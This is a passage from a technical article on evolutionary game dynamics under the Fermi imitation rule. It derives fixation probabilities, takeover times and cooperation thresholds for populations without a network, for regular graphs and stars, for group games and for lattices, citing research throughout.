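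Mutation removes the absorbing states but does not in general restore detailed balance. An example is three players in a row at infinite temperature, where a revising player picks a strategy at random with a small probability μ and otherwise follows the Fermi rule. All three cooperate at first, and the third never changes. In one cycle, the first player defects, the middle player defects, the first cooperates again, and then the middle one does. This cycle needs two mutations, because the first player twice switches to a strategy that her only neighbour is not using. The reverse cycle needs only one mutation, for the middle player to defect first, because copying can produce all the other steps. The reverse cycle is therefore more likely by a factor of 1/μ, whereas detailed balance would require the two to be equally likely.

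Wu and colleagues call the Fermi process "closely related to Glauber dynamics", the standard update rule for the Ising model, and say the process can be mapped onto that model. Both rules use the same S-shaped formula, but Glauber dynamics applies it to the energy change from flipping one spin, while the Fermi rule applies it to the difference between two players' payoffs.

K is still a reasonable measure of noise under the Fermi rule, but raising it does not act like heating a magnet. Heat disorders a magnet even inside regions where all the spins point the same way, whereas copying changes nothing inside a uniform region, however high K is. In the snowdrift game without a network, raising K from zero to infinity has the opposite effect to heating a magnet, because a mixed population stays mixed forever at zero temperature but drifts to a uniform state at infinite temperature.

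## Exact theory for populations without a network

When everyone meets everyone, the number of cooperators fully describes the state of the population, and it changes by at most one per update. The Fermi rule is therefore solvable at every temperature between zero and infinity. Traulsen and colleagues found the solution for any game with two players and two strategies.

### The chance that cooperation takes over

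Suppose that j of the N players cooperate. Each player meets every other player once and adds up the payoffs, so a cooperator and a defector earn

π_C = (j − 1)R + (N − j)S

π_D = jT + (N − j − 1)P.

The number of cooperators rises if a defector revises, draws a cooperator and copies her. It falls if a cooperator revises, draws a defector and copies him. Either pair of draws has probability (j/N) × (N − j)/N, so the chances of gaining and of losing a cooperator in one update are

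gain = (j/N) × (N − j)/N × 1/(1 + exp[−β(π_C − π_D)])

loss = (j/N) × (N − j)/N × 1/(1 + exp[β(π_C − π_D)]).

Dividing the second by the first removes the draws and leaves

loss / gain = exp[−β(π_C − π_D)].

The rest of the calculation depends on this ratio. Let φ_j be the probability that cooperators take over when there are j of them. One update does not change this probability on average, which means that

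gain × (φ_{j+1} − φ_j) = loss × (φ_j − φ_{j−1}).

Each additional cooperator therefore raises the chance of a takeover by exp[−β(π_C − π_D)] times as much as the previous one did. The increases must add up to one, because φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1. Starting with k cooperators, the fixation probability is

φ_k = (W_0 + W_1 + … + W_{k−1}) / (W_0 + W_1 + … + W_{N−1}),

where W_0 = 1 and W_i is the exponential of −β times the sum of the payoff gaps π_C − π_D at j = 1, 2, …, i. At β = 0 every W equals one and the formula gives the neutral result k/N.

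The gap is a straight line in j. Traulsen and colleagues write it as 2uj + 2v, with 2u = R − S − T + P and 2v = −R + SN − PN + P, so that W_i = exp[−βi(i + 1)u − 2βiv]. If u = 0, as in the donation game, the gap is constant, the sums are geometric series, and

φ_k = (exp[−2βvk] − 1) / (exp[−2βvN] − 1).

If u is not zero, the exponent is quadratic in i and the sums have no such exact form. Replacing them by integrals gives

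φ_k = (erf ξ_k − erf ξ_0) / (erf ξ_N − erf ξ_0), with ξ_k = √(β/u) × (ku + v).

Here erf is the error function, the area under a bell curve. The approximation error shrinks as 1/N². Even for populations of 20 players, the formula agreed closely with simulations by Traulsen and colleagues, who ran 10,000 populations for each starting point. When u is negative, as in the snowdrift game, the ξ's are imaginary, but the ratio is still a probability between 0 and 1.

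### A prisoner's dilemma with 20 players

With N = 20, R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2, a cooperator earns 2j + 17 and a defector 2j + 38. The gap is −21 however many players cooperate. In any donation game the gap is −[b + (N − 1)c], and here b = 2 and c = 1. The b appears because a cooperator cannot receive her own donation, so she has one fewer cooperating partner than a defector. Without a network, a larger benefit therefore makes cooperation slightly less likely to succeed.

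If half the players cooperate at the start, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + exp(210β)).

The calculation for rare mutation needs only one more step. A single cooperator takes over with probability ρ_C = φ_1, and a single defector with probability ρ_D = 1 − φ_{N−1}. Both have the same denominator, so ρ_D/ρ_C = W_{N−1}, which is the exponential of −β times the sum of all 19 gaps. That sum is −399. By the result of Fudenberg and Imhof, the long-run frequency of cooperation is then

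ρ_C / (ρ_C + ρ_D) = 1 / (1 + exp(399β)).

| β | K | Takeover from 1 cooperator | Takeover from 10 cooperators | Long-run frequency with rare mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.041 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.0036 | 0.11 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

These temperatures look high because the payoffs are sums over 19 games. Even so, a single decision at K = 100 is close to a coin toss. A cooperator copies a defector with probability 0.55, and a defector copies a cooperator with probability 0.45. A lone mutant's strategy has to spread to 19 more players to take over. The bias of 1.23 to 1 compounds at each of those 19 steps, so in the long run the population spends 54 times as long in full defection as in full cooperation.

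The same sum can be worked out for any payoffs. With rare, unbiased mutation, the long-run frequency of cooperation is 1/(1 + exp(−βG)), where

G = (N − 1) × [N(R + S − T − P)/2 − (R − P)].

If players average their payoffs instead of adding them, the factor N − 1 drops out. For the donation game the frequency is then 1/(1 + exp([b + (N − 1)c]/K)), so the temperature needed to keep cooperation at a given level rises almost in proportion to population size. With b = 2 and c = 1, a frequency of 40 per cent requires a K of about 52 in a population of 20 and about 2,500 in a population of 1,000.

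The longer a takeover lasts, the rarer mutation has to be. At infinite temperature, a successful takeover by one mutant takes 2N(N − 1) updates on average (Altrock and Traulsen), which is 760 for 20 players. Experiments would have to show whether real players spontaneously change strategy less than once per takeover.

### Very large populations

In a large population the share of cooperators, x = j/N, changes almost smoothly. Its average rate of change per Monte Carlo step is the gain probability minus the loss probability. The difference between the two Fermi probabilities is a hyperbolic tangent, so

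dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh[β(π_C − π_D)/2] + random fluctuations of size √(x(1 − x)/N).

The size of the fluctuations does not depend on the temperature, because it comes from the sum of the gain and loss probabilities, and the two Fermi probabilities always add up to one. The fluctuations disappear as N grows, leaving only the first term.

The hyperbolic tangent has the same sign as π_C − π_D. As long as K stays above zero, changing it therefore affects how fast the population moves, but not in which direction or where it comes to rest. In the prisoner's dilemma, defectors always earn more, so cooperation dies out at every finite temperature. Cooperators can survive in the same game on a lattice, so this conclusion depends on the absence of a network.

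In the donation game with averaged payoffs and c = 1, the equation becomes dx/dt = −x(1 − x) tanh(1/(2K)). The time for cooperation to fall from 50 per cent to 1 per cent is then as follows.

| K | Monte Carlo steps |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 92 |
| 100 | 919 |

For small β, the hyperbolic tangent is close to its argument, and the equation becomes the replicator equation with its speed multiplied by β/2. At stronger selection, the two equations differ. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) points out that the Fermi rule, unlike the other update rules it compares, does not lead to the standard replicator equation in the limit of a large population. With two strategies, the difference affects only how fast the population changes. With three or more, the population can also take a different path, because the hyperbolic tangent compresses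 large payoff differences more than small ones.

At high temperature, the table for 20 players gives 50 per cent cooperation and the equation for infinitely many gives none, because they take the limits of K and N in different orders. Payoffs stop mattering if K goes to infinity in a population of fixed size, but if N goes to infinity at a fixed K, even a tiny payoff gap eventually outweighs chance. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, the review by Traulsen and Hauert, puts the boundary for averaged payoffs where N times β is about one. Chance dominates well below that boundary, and the replicator equation predicts the outcome well above it.

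### The stag hunt and the snowdrift game

In the stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors in a population of 20 is 2j − 22, where j is the number of cooperators. Cooperators earn more than defectors only if j is greater than 11. In a finite population, passing this threshold makes cooperation more likely to take over but doesn't guarantee it. The exact sum gives the following probabilities of takeover.

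| Cooperators at the start | β = 0 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 50% | 46% | 33% |
| 15 | 75% | 78% | 96% |

As the temperature falls, the straight line of the neutral case becomes an increasingly steep S-curve around the tipping point. This helps cooperation if the population starts with enough cooperators and hurts it otherwise.

In the snowdrift game with T = 4, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 1, the gap is 18 − 2j, so selection pulls the population towards nine cooperators from either side. At β = 0.05, the chance that cooperation takes over is around 15 per cent for any start between about 5 and 15 cooperators. At β = 0.1, it is near 2 per cent over a wider range of starts. The starting number has little effect within these ranges because the population usually gets close to nine cooperators long before it becomes uniform. The chance is low because full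 cooperation is eleven steps from that point and full defection only nine, and every step against selection becomes less likely as β grows.

In larger populations, a small asymmetry of this kind can almost completely decide which strategy takes over. Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, derive the odds that one strategy rather than the other eventually takes over after a long coexistence. In one of their examples, a snowdrift-type game with R = 0.3, S = T = 1 and P = 0.2, the population settles at about 53 per cent cooperators. With 100 players and β = 0.7, cooperators are about 28 times as likely as defectors to eventually take over, according to their formula, and these odds grow exponentially with N.

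### How long a takeover takes

A fixation probability can be misleading if fixation would take too long to happen in practice. Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Pairwise comparison and selection temperature in evolutionary game dynamics*, calculated the average time until a population becomes uniform. For a snowdrift game with 20 players, a benefit of 1, a shared cost of 0.5 and β = 1, this takes about a billion updates starting from one cooperator, compared with about 140 at infinite temperature. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lower temperature instead shortens the time, because players make fewer mistakes that delay the spread of defection.

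Assaf and Mobilia show how the time in snowdrift-type games depends on population size and temperature together. With averaged payoffs, the average wait for a takeover by cooperators grows as

√N × exp[βN(T − R)² / (2(T − R + S − P))],

and the wait for defectors is the same with (S − P)² in place of (T − R)². In the snowdrift game with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, both exponents equal N/(4K). At K = 1, going from 100 to 200 players lengthens the wait by a factor of about 10¹¹. Long-lived coexistence therefore appears once N is much larger than 4K, and the frequency of cooperation that an observer would see is then the level set by the replicator equation, one half, rather than 0 or 1. The derivation assumes that the population settles into this mix before either strategy takes over, so it does not cover temperatures so high that K is comparable to N.

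At those high temperatures, the payoffs change the neutral times only slightly. Altrock and Traulsen calculated this change to first order in β. In a large population, the average time until a lone mutant dies out or takes over depends only on the difference between the mutant's payoff against a resident and a resident's payoff against another resident, which is S − P for a cooperator among defectors. The other payoffs hardly matter because most mutants disappear while they are still rare.

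The duration of a successful takeover depends instead on R − S − T + P. If T − R is larger than P − S, defectors who take over under weak selection need longer than they would if payoffs had no effect, even though they earn more than cooperators throughout. Altrock and Traulsen call this result counterintuitive. It occurs because the defectors' advantage shrinks as they spread, and to first order only this change in the advantage affects the duration. The effect resembles a weak version of the pull towards the middle in the snowdrift game. Under stronger selection, the advantage itself outweighs this effect and the takeover becomes faster again. In the donation game, T − R equals P − S, so payoffs have no first-order effect on the duration.

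### Which results carry over to other update rules

Much of what theorists know about weak selection comes from the Moran process, so it matters whether the Fermi rule gives the same results. Wu and colleagues compared the two in 2010 by expanding the fixation probability of a single mutant in powers of β. They considered any rule in which a player copies another with probability g(β × payoff difference), where g is smooth, nondecreasing, and positive when payoffs are equal.

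The first-order term is proportional to 2g′(0)/g(0), where g′(0) is the slope of the copying curve at equal payoffs, and the second-order term is proportional to the square of that quantity. Up to second order, then, all such rules give the same fixation probability as the Fermi rule with β multiplied by 2g′(0)/g(0), a factor that equals one for the Fermi rule itself. For example, suppose players are reluctant to change and copy with probability 1/(1 + exp[α − β × payoff difference]). With α = 2, a player copies someone with equal earnings only 12 per cent of the time. The scaling factor is 2/(1 + exp(−2)), or 1.76, so under weak selection this reluctance has the same effect on the fixation probability as dividing K by 1.76.

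Moran processes generally agree with the Fermi rule only to first order. Their second-order term also depends on the curvature of the function that converts payoff to fitness, and on the payoffs themselves rather than only their differences. With exponential fitness, the agreement extends to second order.

The best-known result that all these processes share is the one-third rule. In games such as the stag hunt, with a large population and weak selection, a single cooperator is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant, whose chance is 1/N, if the tipping point is below one third. Traulsen and Hauert explain that an invading mutant plays, on average, about a third of its games against its own type and two thirds against the other type. Cooperation is therefore favoured if R + 2S is greater than T + 2P.

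Wu and colleagues constructed a copying rule for which the one-third rule fails. If the copying probability is 1/(1 + exp[−(β × payoff difference)³]), the curve is flat at equal payoffs, the first two terms vanish, and the sign of the third term does not generally change at one third. This copying rule is contrived, but it shows that the one-third rule requires a small payoff difference to have a proportionate effect on copying.

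A more practical limit of the one-third rule is that it assumes β is small compared with 1/N, where N is the population size. Assaf and Mobilia show that if β stays fixed while N grows, the chance that a few mutants cross the tipping point becomes exponentially small wherever the tipping point lies. Selection then opposes the mutants in every stag hunt, including those where weak selection would favour them.

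### When temperature changes which strategy wins

Under rare mutation, the long-run frequency of cooperation is 1/(1 + exp(−βG)), which is above one half if G is positive and below one half if G is negative. Since G does not depend on β, changing the temperature cannot make the rarer strategy the more common one. In a large stag hunt, G is positive if the tipping point is below one half. With a tipping point of 0.4 and weak selection, a lone cooperator is less likely to take over than a neutral mutant, but the population still spends most of its time cooperating because a lone defector is even less likely to take over.

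Wu, García and colleagues (2013) showed in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* that, for two-player games with two strategies, the ranking is the same at every β under any imitation rule of the kind above. In games with three or more players, whether the ranking stays the same depends on the rule. The Fermi rule preserves it, because the ratio of losses to gains is still an exponential and the payoff gaps still add up in its exponent. A copying curve based on the error function looks almost the same as the Fermi curve, but it reversed the ranking as β rose in one three-player game.

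With three strategies, their ranking by frequency can change with β even under the Fermi rule. The calculation treats each uniform population as a state and uses the fixation probabilities of single mutants as the chances of moving between states, a method that *Cost-effective external interference for promoting the evolution of cooperation* sets out for the Fermi rule. The resulting frequencies depend on all the pairwise fixation probabilities, which respond to β at different rates. Wu, García and colleagues drew the payoffs of three-strategy games at random and found at least one change of rank in about a quarter of them. With more strategies, changes became almost certain. They also proved that the ranking can change at intermediate β even in games where all strategies are equally common in both the weak and the strong limit, so checking only the two limits can miss a change.

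One of their examples is a cooperation game that includes players who contribute to a common pool and also give up some of their payoff to punish defectors. Under a Moran process, punishers were the most common type when selection was weak, but defectors were the most common when it was moderate. In a game with punishment or any other third option, the most common strategy at high temperature may therefore not be the most common at a lower one.

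### When the payoffs themselves fluctuate

The temperature describes noise in copying. Noise can also come from payoffs that change over time, for example if cooperation has a higher payoff in a good season. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) added a random term to the payoff table, redrawn at every time step and shared by the whole population. The term averaged zero, so it favoured neither strategy directly.

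They first used birth-death updating, in which players with higher payoffs are more likely to be chosen to pass their strategy to a random other player. Under this rule, the fluctuations added a force towards an even mix. In a prisoner's dilemma with R = 1, S = −1, T = 8 and P = 0, moderate fluctuations allowed cooperators and defectors to coexist if enough players cooperated at the start, and stronger ones made coexistence the only outcome. At a selection intensity of 0.1, however, their equation gives coexistence from every mixed start only if the standard deviation of each payoff is more than about 4.5 times its average size.

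The same fluctuations had no effect on the dynamics under pairwise comparison, which includes the Fermi rule, because the copying curve has a symmetry that birth-death updating lacks. Near equal payoffs the curve is almost a straight line, so a good draw for cooperators raises their growth by as much as an equally bad draw lowers it.

The calculation by Wang, Su and colleagues assumes weak selection, but the hyperbolic tangent can also be used to work out the effect of fluctuations at lower temperatures. If the payoff gap is equally likely to be above or below its average by the same amount, the average of the two tangents always has the same sign as the average gap. Fluctuations that are redrawn at every update can therefore slow the decline of cooperation in a large population under the Fermi rule, but they cannot prevent it. In a donation game with c = 1 and K = 1, for example, letting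 the gap of −1 fluctuate up or down by 3 reduces the average pull towards defection from 0.46 to 0.10, the same as at a temperature of about 4.9 without fluctuations.

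## Theory for graphs at high temperature

Without a network, cooperators in a large prisoner's dilemma die out at every finite temperature. On a graph they can form clusters, in which cooperators meet each other more often than defectors meet them. Whether clustering is enough depends on the graph, the game and the temperature. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* cites a proof that no efficient algorithm can answer this question in general unless P = NP. Near infinite temperature the problem is manageable because payoffs only slightly change the dynamics from those of the voter model, which has already been solved.

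By the usual test, selection favours cooperation if weak payoff effects raise a lone, randomly placed cooperator's chance of taking over above 1/N, its value in the voter model. Selection opposes cooperation if they lower that chance.

### How payoffs disturb the voter model

For small β, a player copies a neighbour with probability 1/2 plus β/4 times the neighbour's payoff advantage. The 1/2 on its own leaves the weighted frequency ω unchanged on average. The payoff term shifts ω, but only at mixed links, those between a cooperator and a defector. Suppose the cooperator on such a link earns π_C and the defector π_D. Adding up both directions of copying gives an expected change in ω per update of

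β / (2N × sum of k_i) × the sum of (π_C − π_D) over all mixed links.

The chance that cooperation takes over is the starting value of ω plus the sum of its expected changes until the population becomes uniform. Each change contains a factor β, so to first order one can average the changes over the paths of the undisturbed voter model. Yu-Ting Chen proved that this step is valid for a class of models that includes death-birth updating. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (McAvoy, Allen and Nowak, 2020) derives a more general condition that also covers the Fermi rule.

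Wang and colleagues give the condition for the Fermi rule in a compact form. Selection favours cooperation if

the sum of E[(x_i − x_j)(π_i − π_j)] over all neighbours i and j is positive,

where x_i is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, and E is an average over the mixed states that the voter model passes through. A link contributes only if its two players differ, so the condition compares what cooperators and defectors earn across mixed links. The game enters only through the payoffs π, and one can therefore use the same condition for any game.

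### Coalescence times

The average depends on how often two players use the same strategy in the voter model. Each player copied her strategy from a neighbour, who copied it from one of her own neighbours, and so on. Traced backwards, this line of descent is a random walk on the graph. If the walks from players i and j meet, both players got their strategy from the same earlier player and must now agree.

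The coalescence time τ_ij is the average number of steps until the two walks meet, when each step moves one of them, chosen with equal probability, to a random neighbour. It is zero if i and j are the same player. Otherwise

τ_ij = 1 + 1/2 × (average of τ_kj over the neighbours k of i) + 1/2 × (average of τ_ik over the neighbours k of j).

If the population starts with one randomly placed cooperator, players i and j use different strategies for an average of τ_ij updates of the voter model, or 2τ_ij updates of the Fermi rule at infinite temperature. Players with a short coalescence time τ_ij therefore tend to have the same strategy.

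The conditions for cooperation depend only on averages of these times. Let τ_1 be the average for the two ends of a one-step walk, which are neighbours, and τ_2 the average for the two ends of a two-step walk, which may end where it started. Each walk starts at a player chosen with probability proportional to her number of links.

On a regular graph, where everyone has the same number of neighbours k, the two averages are τ_1 = N − 1 and τ_2 = N − 2. Two independent walkers visit all N² combinations of positions equally often, so they are in the same place 1/N of the time and meet every N steps on average. The first step after a meeting puts them at the ends of a one-step walk, which leaves an average of N − 1 steps until the next meeting. One more step by either walker puts them at the ends of a two-step walk, which leaves an average of N − 2.

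### The donation game on a regular graph

In the donation game with payoffs summed over neighbours, the chance that a single cooperator takes over is, to first order,

ρ_C = 1/N + (kβ/2N) × [b(τ_2 − τ_1) − cτ_1].

The last term is the cost, which puts a cooperator behind whenever her neighbour defects. The term with b compares the partners of two neighbouring players. A cooperator's own partners are one step away from her, and her neighbour's partners are two steps away. Clustering would give her an advantage if her own partners shared her strategy more often than her neighbour's partners did, which requires τ_2 to be larger than τ_1. But she is herself one of her neighbour's partners, and this makes τ_2 smaller by one. Inserting the two values gives

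ρ_C = 1/N − (kβ/2N) × [b + c(N − 1)].

Both terms in the bracket are positive, so near infinite temperature the Fermi rule works against cooperation on every regular graph, however large b is. McAvoy and colleagues prove the same result. If players average their payoffs, the factor k disappears and the formula is the same for a ring, a square lattice and a complete graph of the same size, so the network has no first-order effect on a lone cooperator's chances.

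This extends to all games with two players and two strategies. On any graph, weak selection makes a lone cooperator more likely to take over than a lone defector if

σR + S > T + σP,

where σ, the structure coefficient, depends on the graph and the update rule but not on the payoffs. Under the Fermi rule on a regular graph, σ is 1 − 2/N, exactly as without a network. In the lattice game with R = 1 and P = S = 0, the condition becomes T < 1 − 2/N, so selection opposes cooperation as soon as there is any temptation to defect.

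In the donation game, the first-order effect on the long-run frequency of cooperation remains negative at every rate of unbiased mutation. Let q_1 be the probability that two neighbours got their strategies from the same earlier player with no mutation since, and let q_2 be the same probability for the two ends of a two-step walk. Tracing either neighbour's history back one event replaces the pair with the ends of a two-step walk, unless the event was a mutation, so q_1 is smaller than q_2. The first-order effect has the sign of b(q_1 − q_2) − c(1 − q_1), which is therefore negative.

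Repeated play can reverse the result. McAvoy and colleagues also consider players who either always defect or play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then repeating the partner's last move. After each round, another follows with probability λ. On a regular graph, their condition for selection to favour tit-for-tat reduces to

b/c > (N − 1 − λ) / (λ(N − 1) − 1)

if λ(N − 1) is greater than one. In a large population the threshold is close to 1/λ, so a benefit of a little over twice the cost is enough if another round follows half the time. The number of neighbours is again irrelevant. Cooperation succeeds here because tit-for-tat players stop helping defectors, and it would do so without a network too.

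### Why death-birth updating favours cooperation

Under death-birth updating, where all neighbours of a vacant place compete to fill it, the condition for selection to favour cooperation is

b(τ_3 − τ_1) − cτ_2 > 0,

where τ_3 is the average coalescence time for the ends of a three-step walk. On a regular graph τ_3 is N + N/k − 3, so cooperation needs

b/c > k(N − 2)/(N − 2k),

provided that N is greater than 2k. In a large population this becomes b/c > k. Ohtsuki, Hauert, Lieberman and Nowak found this rule in 2006 with pair approximation, a method that tracks how often neighbouring players have the same strategy and ignores larger patterns. It assumes an infinite population and a graph without triangles. The exact formula has no term for triangles, so for the donation game that second assumption turns out not to matter.

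The difference between the two update rules is easiest to explain by counting partners. If we leave out one neighbour of each player, a competing cooperator and defector each have k − 1 neighbours left. In the pair approximation that Wang and colleagues describe, the probability that one of these neighbours cooperates is 1/(k − 1) higher for the cooperator than for the defector. Clustering therefore gives the cooperator, on average, exactly one more cooperating partner among these neighbours.

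Under the Fermi rule, the competing cooperator and defector are neighbours, so they also interact with each other. The defector receives b from this interaction and the cooperator receives nothing, which cancels the cooperator's benefit from clustering. Her payoff is therefore lower than the defector's by her total cost, kc. Under death-birth updating, the competitors are both neighbours of the vacant site. The player who previously occupied it treated them alike, so the cooperator keeps the benefit of clustering. Her payoff exceeds the defector's by b − kc, which is positive if b/c > k.

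With 100 players, four neighbours each, b = 5, c = 1 and β = 0.001, the first-order formulas give a lone cooperator a 0.79 per cent chance of taking over under the Fermi rule and a 1.03 per cent chance under death-birth updating. The neutral value is 1 per cent. On this graph, death-birth updating raises the chance above neutral when b/c exceeds 4.26.

The gap between death-birth updating and the Fermi rule is just as clear in other games. On a large regular graph with death-birth updating, σ is about (k + 1)/(k − 1), or 5/3 when k = 4. In the lattice game, selection then favours cooperation up to T = 5/3. A theorem about death-birth updating therefore gives little information about how the Fermi rule behaves on the same lattice, even at the same high temperature.

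### Graphs with hubs

When players have different numbers of neighbours, the outcome depends on how they combine their payoffs. The relation τ_2 = τ_1 − 1 holds on every graph because one step separates the two kinds of pair. If players average their payoffs, the first-order effect therefore has the sign of −b − cτ_1 on every graph. The same is true if links have different strengths and players copy strong contacts more often. Under death-birth updating, by contrast, strong ties between pairs of players help cooperation most, and *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* shows that the threshold for b/c can fall almost to one.

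If players sum their payoffs instead, hubs can make cooperation succeed under the Fermi rule. The simplest case is a star with n outer players. The formula of McAvoy and colleagues then reduces to

b/c > (n + 1)(3n − 1)/(n² − 6n + 1).

On a star with five or fewer outer players, no benefit b is large enough. With six, b must be more than 119 times the cost c. The threshold falls to about 7.8 times c with ten outer players and about 3.2 times c with 99, and it approaches 3 times c as the star grows.

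With 99 outer players, b = 4 and c = 1, a cooperating hub with j cooperating partners earns 4j − 99, which is more than a defecting outer player's 4 once j reaches 26. Each further player who copies the hub adds 4 to the hub's payoff, which makes others more likely to copy it. A defecting hub also earns a lot if its partners cooperate, but it loses 4 each time one of them copies it. Summing payoffs over the hub's many partners makes these changes large.

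McAvoy and colleagues also calculated the thresholds for other graphs with hubs. The values below are for the donation game with summed payoffs and very many outer players. In the last row, six central players are each linked to everyone else, and the outer players are linked only to those six.

| Graph | Fermi rule | Death-birth updating |
|---|---|---|
| One star | 3 | never |
| Two stars joined at their hubs | 7/3 | 1 |
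| Five stars with all hubs joined | 19/9 | 1 |
| Central group of six | 23 | never |

Whether the Fermi rule or death-birth updating is better for cooperation depends on the graph. A single star supports cooperation only under the Fermi rule, while a regular graph supports it only under death-birth updating. Hubs do not guarantee cooperation under either rule. Under the Fermi rule, a graph with a central group of six has a far higher threshold than a star. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three types of network under death-birth updating, each with about four neighbours per player. The network with pronounced hubs needed the highest b/c.

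When players sum their payoffs over different numbers of neighbours, adding a constant to the payoff table changes the payoff differences between them. To first order, this favours neither strategy on average if the initial cooperator is placed at random, because every player in the voter model is then equally likely to be a cooperator at any later time, however many neighbours she has. At lower temperatures, the constant can still affect how often players cooperate.

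The threshold falls further if a cooperator pays a fixed cost c and divides a fixed benefit b among her neighbours. On a regular graph, this only rescales the donation game, and cooperation still fails under the Fermi rule. On a star, the threshold is about 6/n, so selection can favour cooperation even when c exceeds b. This is impossible in the ordinary donation game, because no cooperator earns more than any defector when b is no greater than c.

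The star is also symmetric enough to solve at lower temperatures. McAvoy and colleagues solved it for 500 players with a divided benefit and rare mutation. At infinite temperature, the population spends half its time in full cooperation. As the temperature falls, this share rises to a peak of about 64 per cent for b = 0.1 and c = 1, and about 66 per cent for b = 2 and c = 1. Cooperation is therefore most common at an intermediate temperature. Payoffs under full cooperation are very unequal. In the first case, the hub earns 48.9 and every other player loses about 1.

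McAvoy and colleagues calculated thresholds for less extreme networks, using random graphs of 100 players in which every possible link exists with the same probability. When links were sparse, a large enough benefit made cooperation succeed under the Fermi rule in both versions of the game. With slightly more links, cooperation could succeed only if cooperators divided a fixed benefit. Whether cooperation can succeed on a real social network may therefore depend on whether helping one more person costs more.

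### Groups of more than two

People often cooperate in groups, which a network of pairs cannot fully describe. In a public goods game, each cooperator contributes c, and all m members of the group equally share r times the total contributions. A cooperator gets back rc/m from her own contribution, so defecting gives a higher payoff when r is less than m.

In *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied populations where everyone belongs to k groups of m players. They varied how many groups a player samples before revising her strategy and how many members she consults in each. Using an extended pair approximation, they found that under weak selection these choices affect cooperation only through what they call information diversity, the probability that two of the strategies she considers come from different groups. Cooperation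 needs a lower r when information diversity is higher.

Under the Fermi rule, a player compares herself with one other member of one group. Both belong to that group, so information diversity is zero, its lowest possible value. The formula of Lin and colleagues then gives a threshold of r = m, where contributing no longer has a net cost. Cooperation therefore never succeeds in the range where there is a dilemma. As with pairs, this is because the neighbour she compares herself with shares in what she contributes.

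For six groups of four players each, the threshold is 4 under the Fermi rule. It falls to about 3.37 if a player picks one member from each of two groups and copies one of them with odds that depend on their payoffs, and to about 3.48 if she compares herself with everyone in all six groups. Consulting more people therefore lowers the threshold less than consulting people from different groups and ignoring one's own payoff.

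Lin and colleagues prove that this ordering of rules holds for every social dilemma in their framework, including games where contributions have no effect until enough players make them. In a snowdrift game for groups, rules with low information diversity were worse for cooperation on networks than in an unstructured population. Under the Fermi rule, networks can therefore fail to help cooperation or even reduce it. The proofs apply to large populations where all groups are the same size and every player belongs to the same number of groups. Pair approximation is not exact when groups overlap heavily, although simulations on two real networks of overlapping groups showed the same tendency.

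### Infinite lattices

The results for finite graphs hold for fixed N as β goes to zero. Mathematicians have also studied dynamics close to the voter model on infinite lattices, where no strategy can take over by chance in a finite time. In *Voter model perturbations and reaction diffusion equations*, Cox, Durrett and Perkins (2013) prove that in three or more dimensions, after a suitable rescaling of space and time, the local frequency of each strategy follows a reaction-diffusion equation, in which the frequency spreads out in space and grows or shrinks at each point. In one application, they confirm the rule of Ohtsuki and coworkers for death-birth updating on certain infinite graphs.

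The same reasoning can be applied to the Fermi rule. Let e be the probability that two random walks starting at neighbouring sites never meet. With averaged payoffs, the benefit terms cancel exactly in an infinite population, and where the frequency x is the same everywhere it changes per Monte Carlo step by

dx/dt = −(βce/2) x(1 − x).

Without a network, e is one, which gives the high-temperature equation found earlier. On a cubic lattice, e is about 0.66, so clustering slows the decline of cooperation by about a third but does not stop it. At K = 100 and c = 1, cooperation would take about 1,400 steps to fall from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, compared with 919 without a network. On a square lattice, two walks always meet eventually, so e is zero and this equation does not apply.

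### How high the temperature has to be

The first-order formula is accurate only if its correction is small compared with 1/N. On a regular graph with summed payoffs, this means that

kβ[b + c(N − 1)]/2

must be much less than one. In a large population K must therefore be much greater than kcN/2. As without a network, the bias in each decision accumulates over a takeover, so it is not enough for a single payoff difference to be small compared with K.

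In the 20-player prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, the approximation fails quickly as β increases. At β = 0.001, it gives a lone cooperator a 4.0 per cent chance of taking over, close to the exact 4.1 per cent. At β = 0.01, it gives minus 5 per cent, while the exact value is 0.36 per cent. For the approximation to hold on a square lattice of 160,000 players with c = 1, K would have to be far above 320,000. Simulations with long-lived cooperation use temperatures many orders of magnitude lower, so they do not contradict the theory.

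The predicted threshold can remain useful even when the predicted probability is inaccurate. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* reports simulations of death-birth updating on four types of network with 100 players and a selection strength of 0.025. Population size times selection strength is therefore 2.5, which is not small, yet cooperation began to succeed at a benefit close to the predicted one. Lin and colleagues also found the same ordering of update rules at selection strengths of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. These tests support the thresholds for moderately weak selection in populations like these, but they cannot establish them for a large lattice at low temperature.

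A threshold also shows only whether payoffs help cooperation, not how much, and *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) warns that thresholds alone are not enough to compare networks. A network with a low threshold may only slightly raise the chance that cooperation takes over. The fixation probability can also be the wrong measure, because it predicts the average frequency of cooperation only if mutation is rare. *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (McAvoy and Wakeley, 2022) points out that when strategies can coexist for long periods, the highest mutation rate that counts as rare falls exponentially with population size.

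McAvoy and Wakeley calculate the first-order effect of payoffs on the average frequency directly, for any mutation rate. On networks where individuals have different numbers of neighbours, they find that the mutation rate can determine whether selection favours a cooperative strategy, as well as how strongly. A threshold calculated for rare mutation may therefore not apply on such networks when people often experiment.

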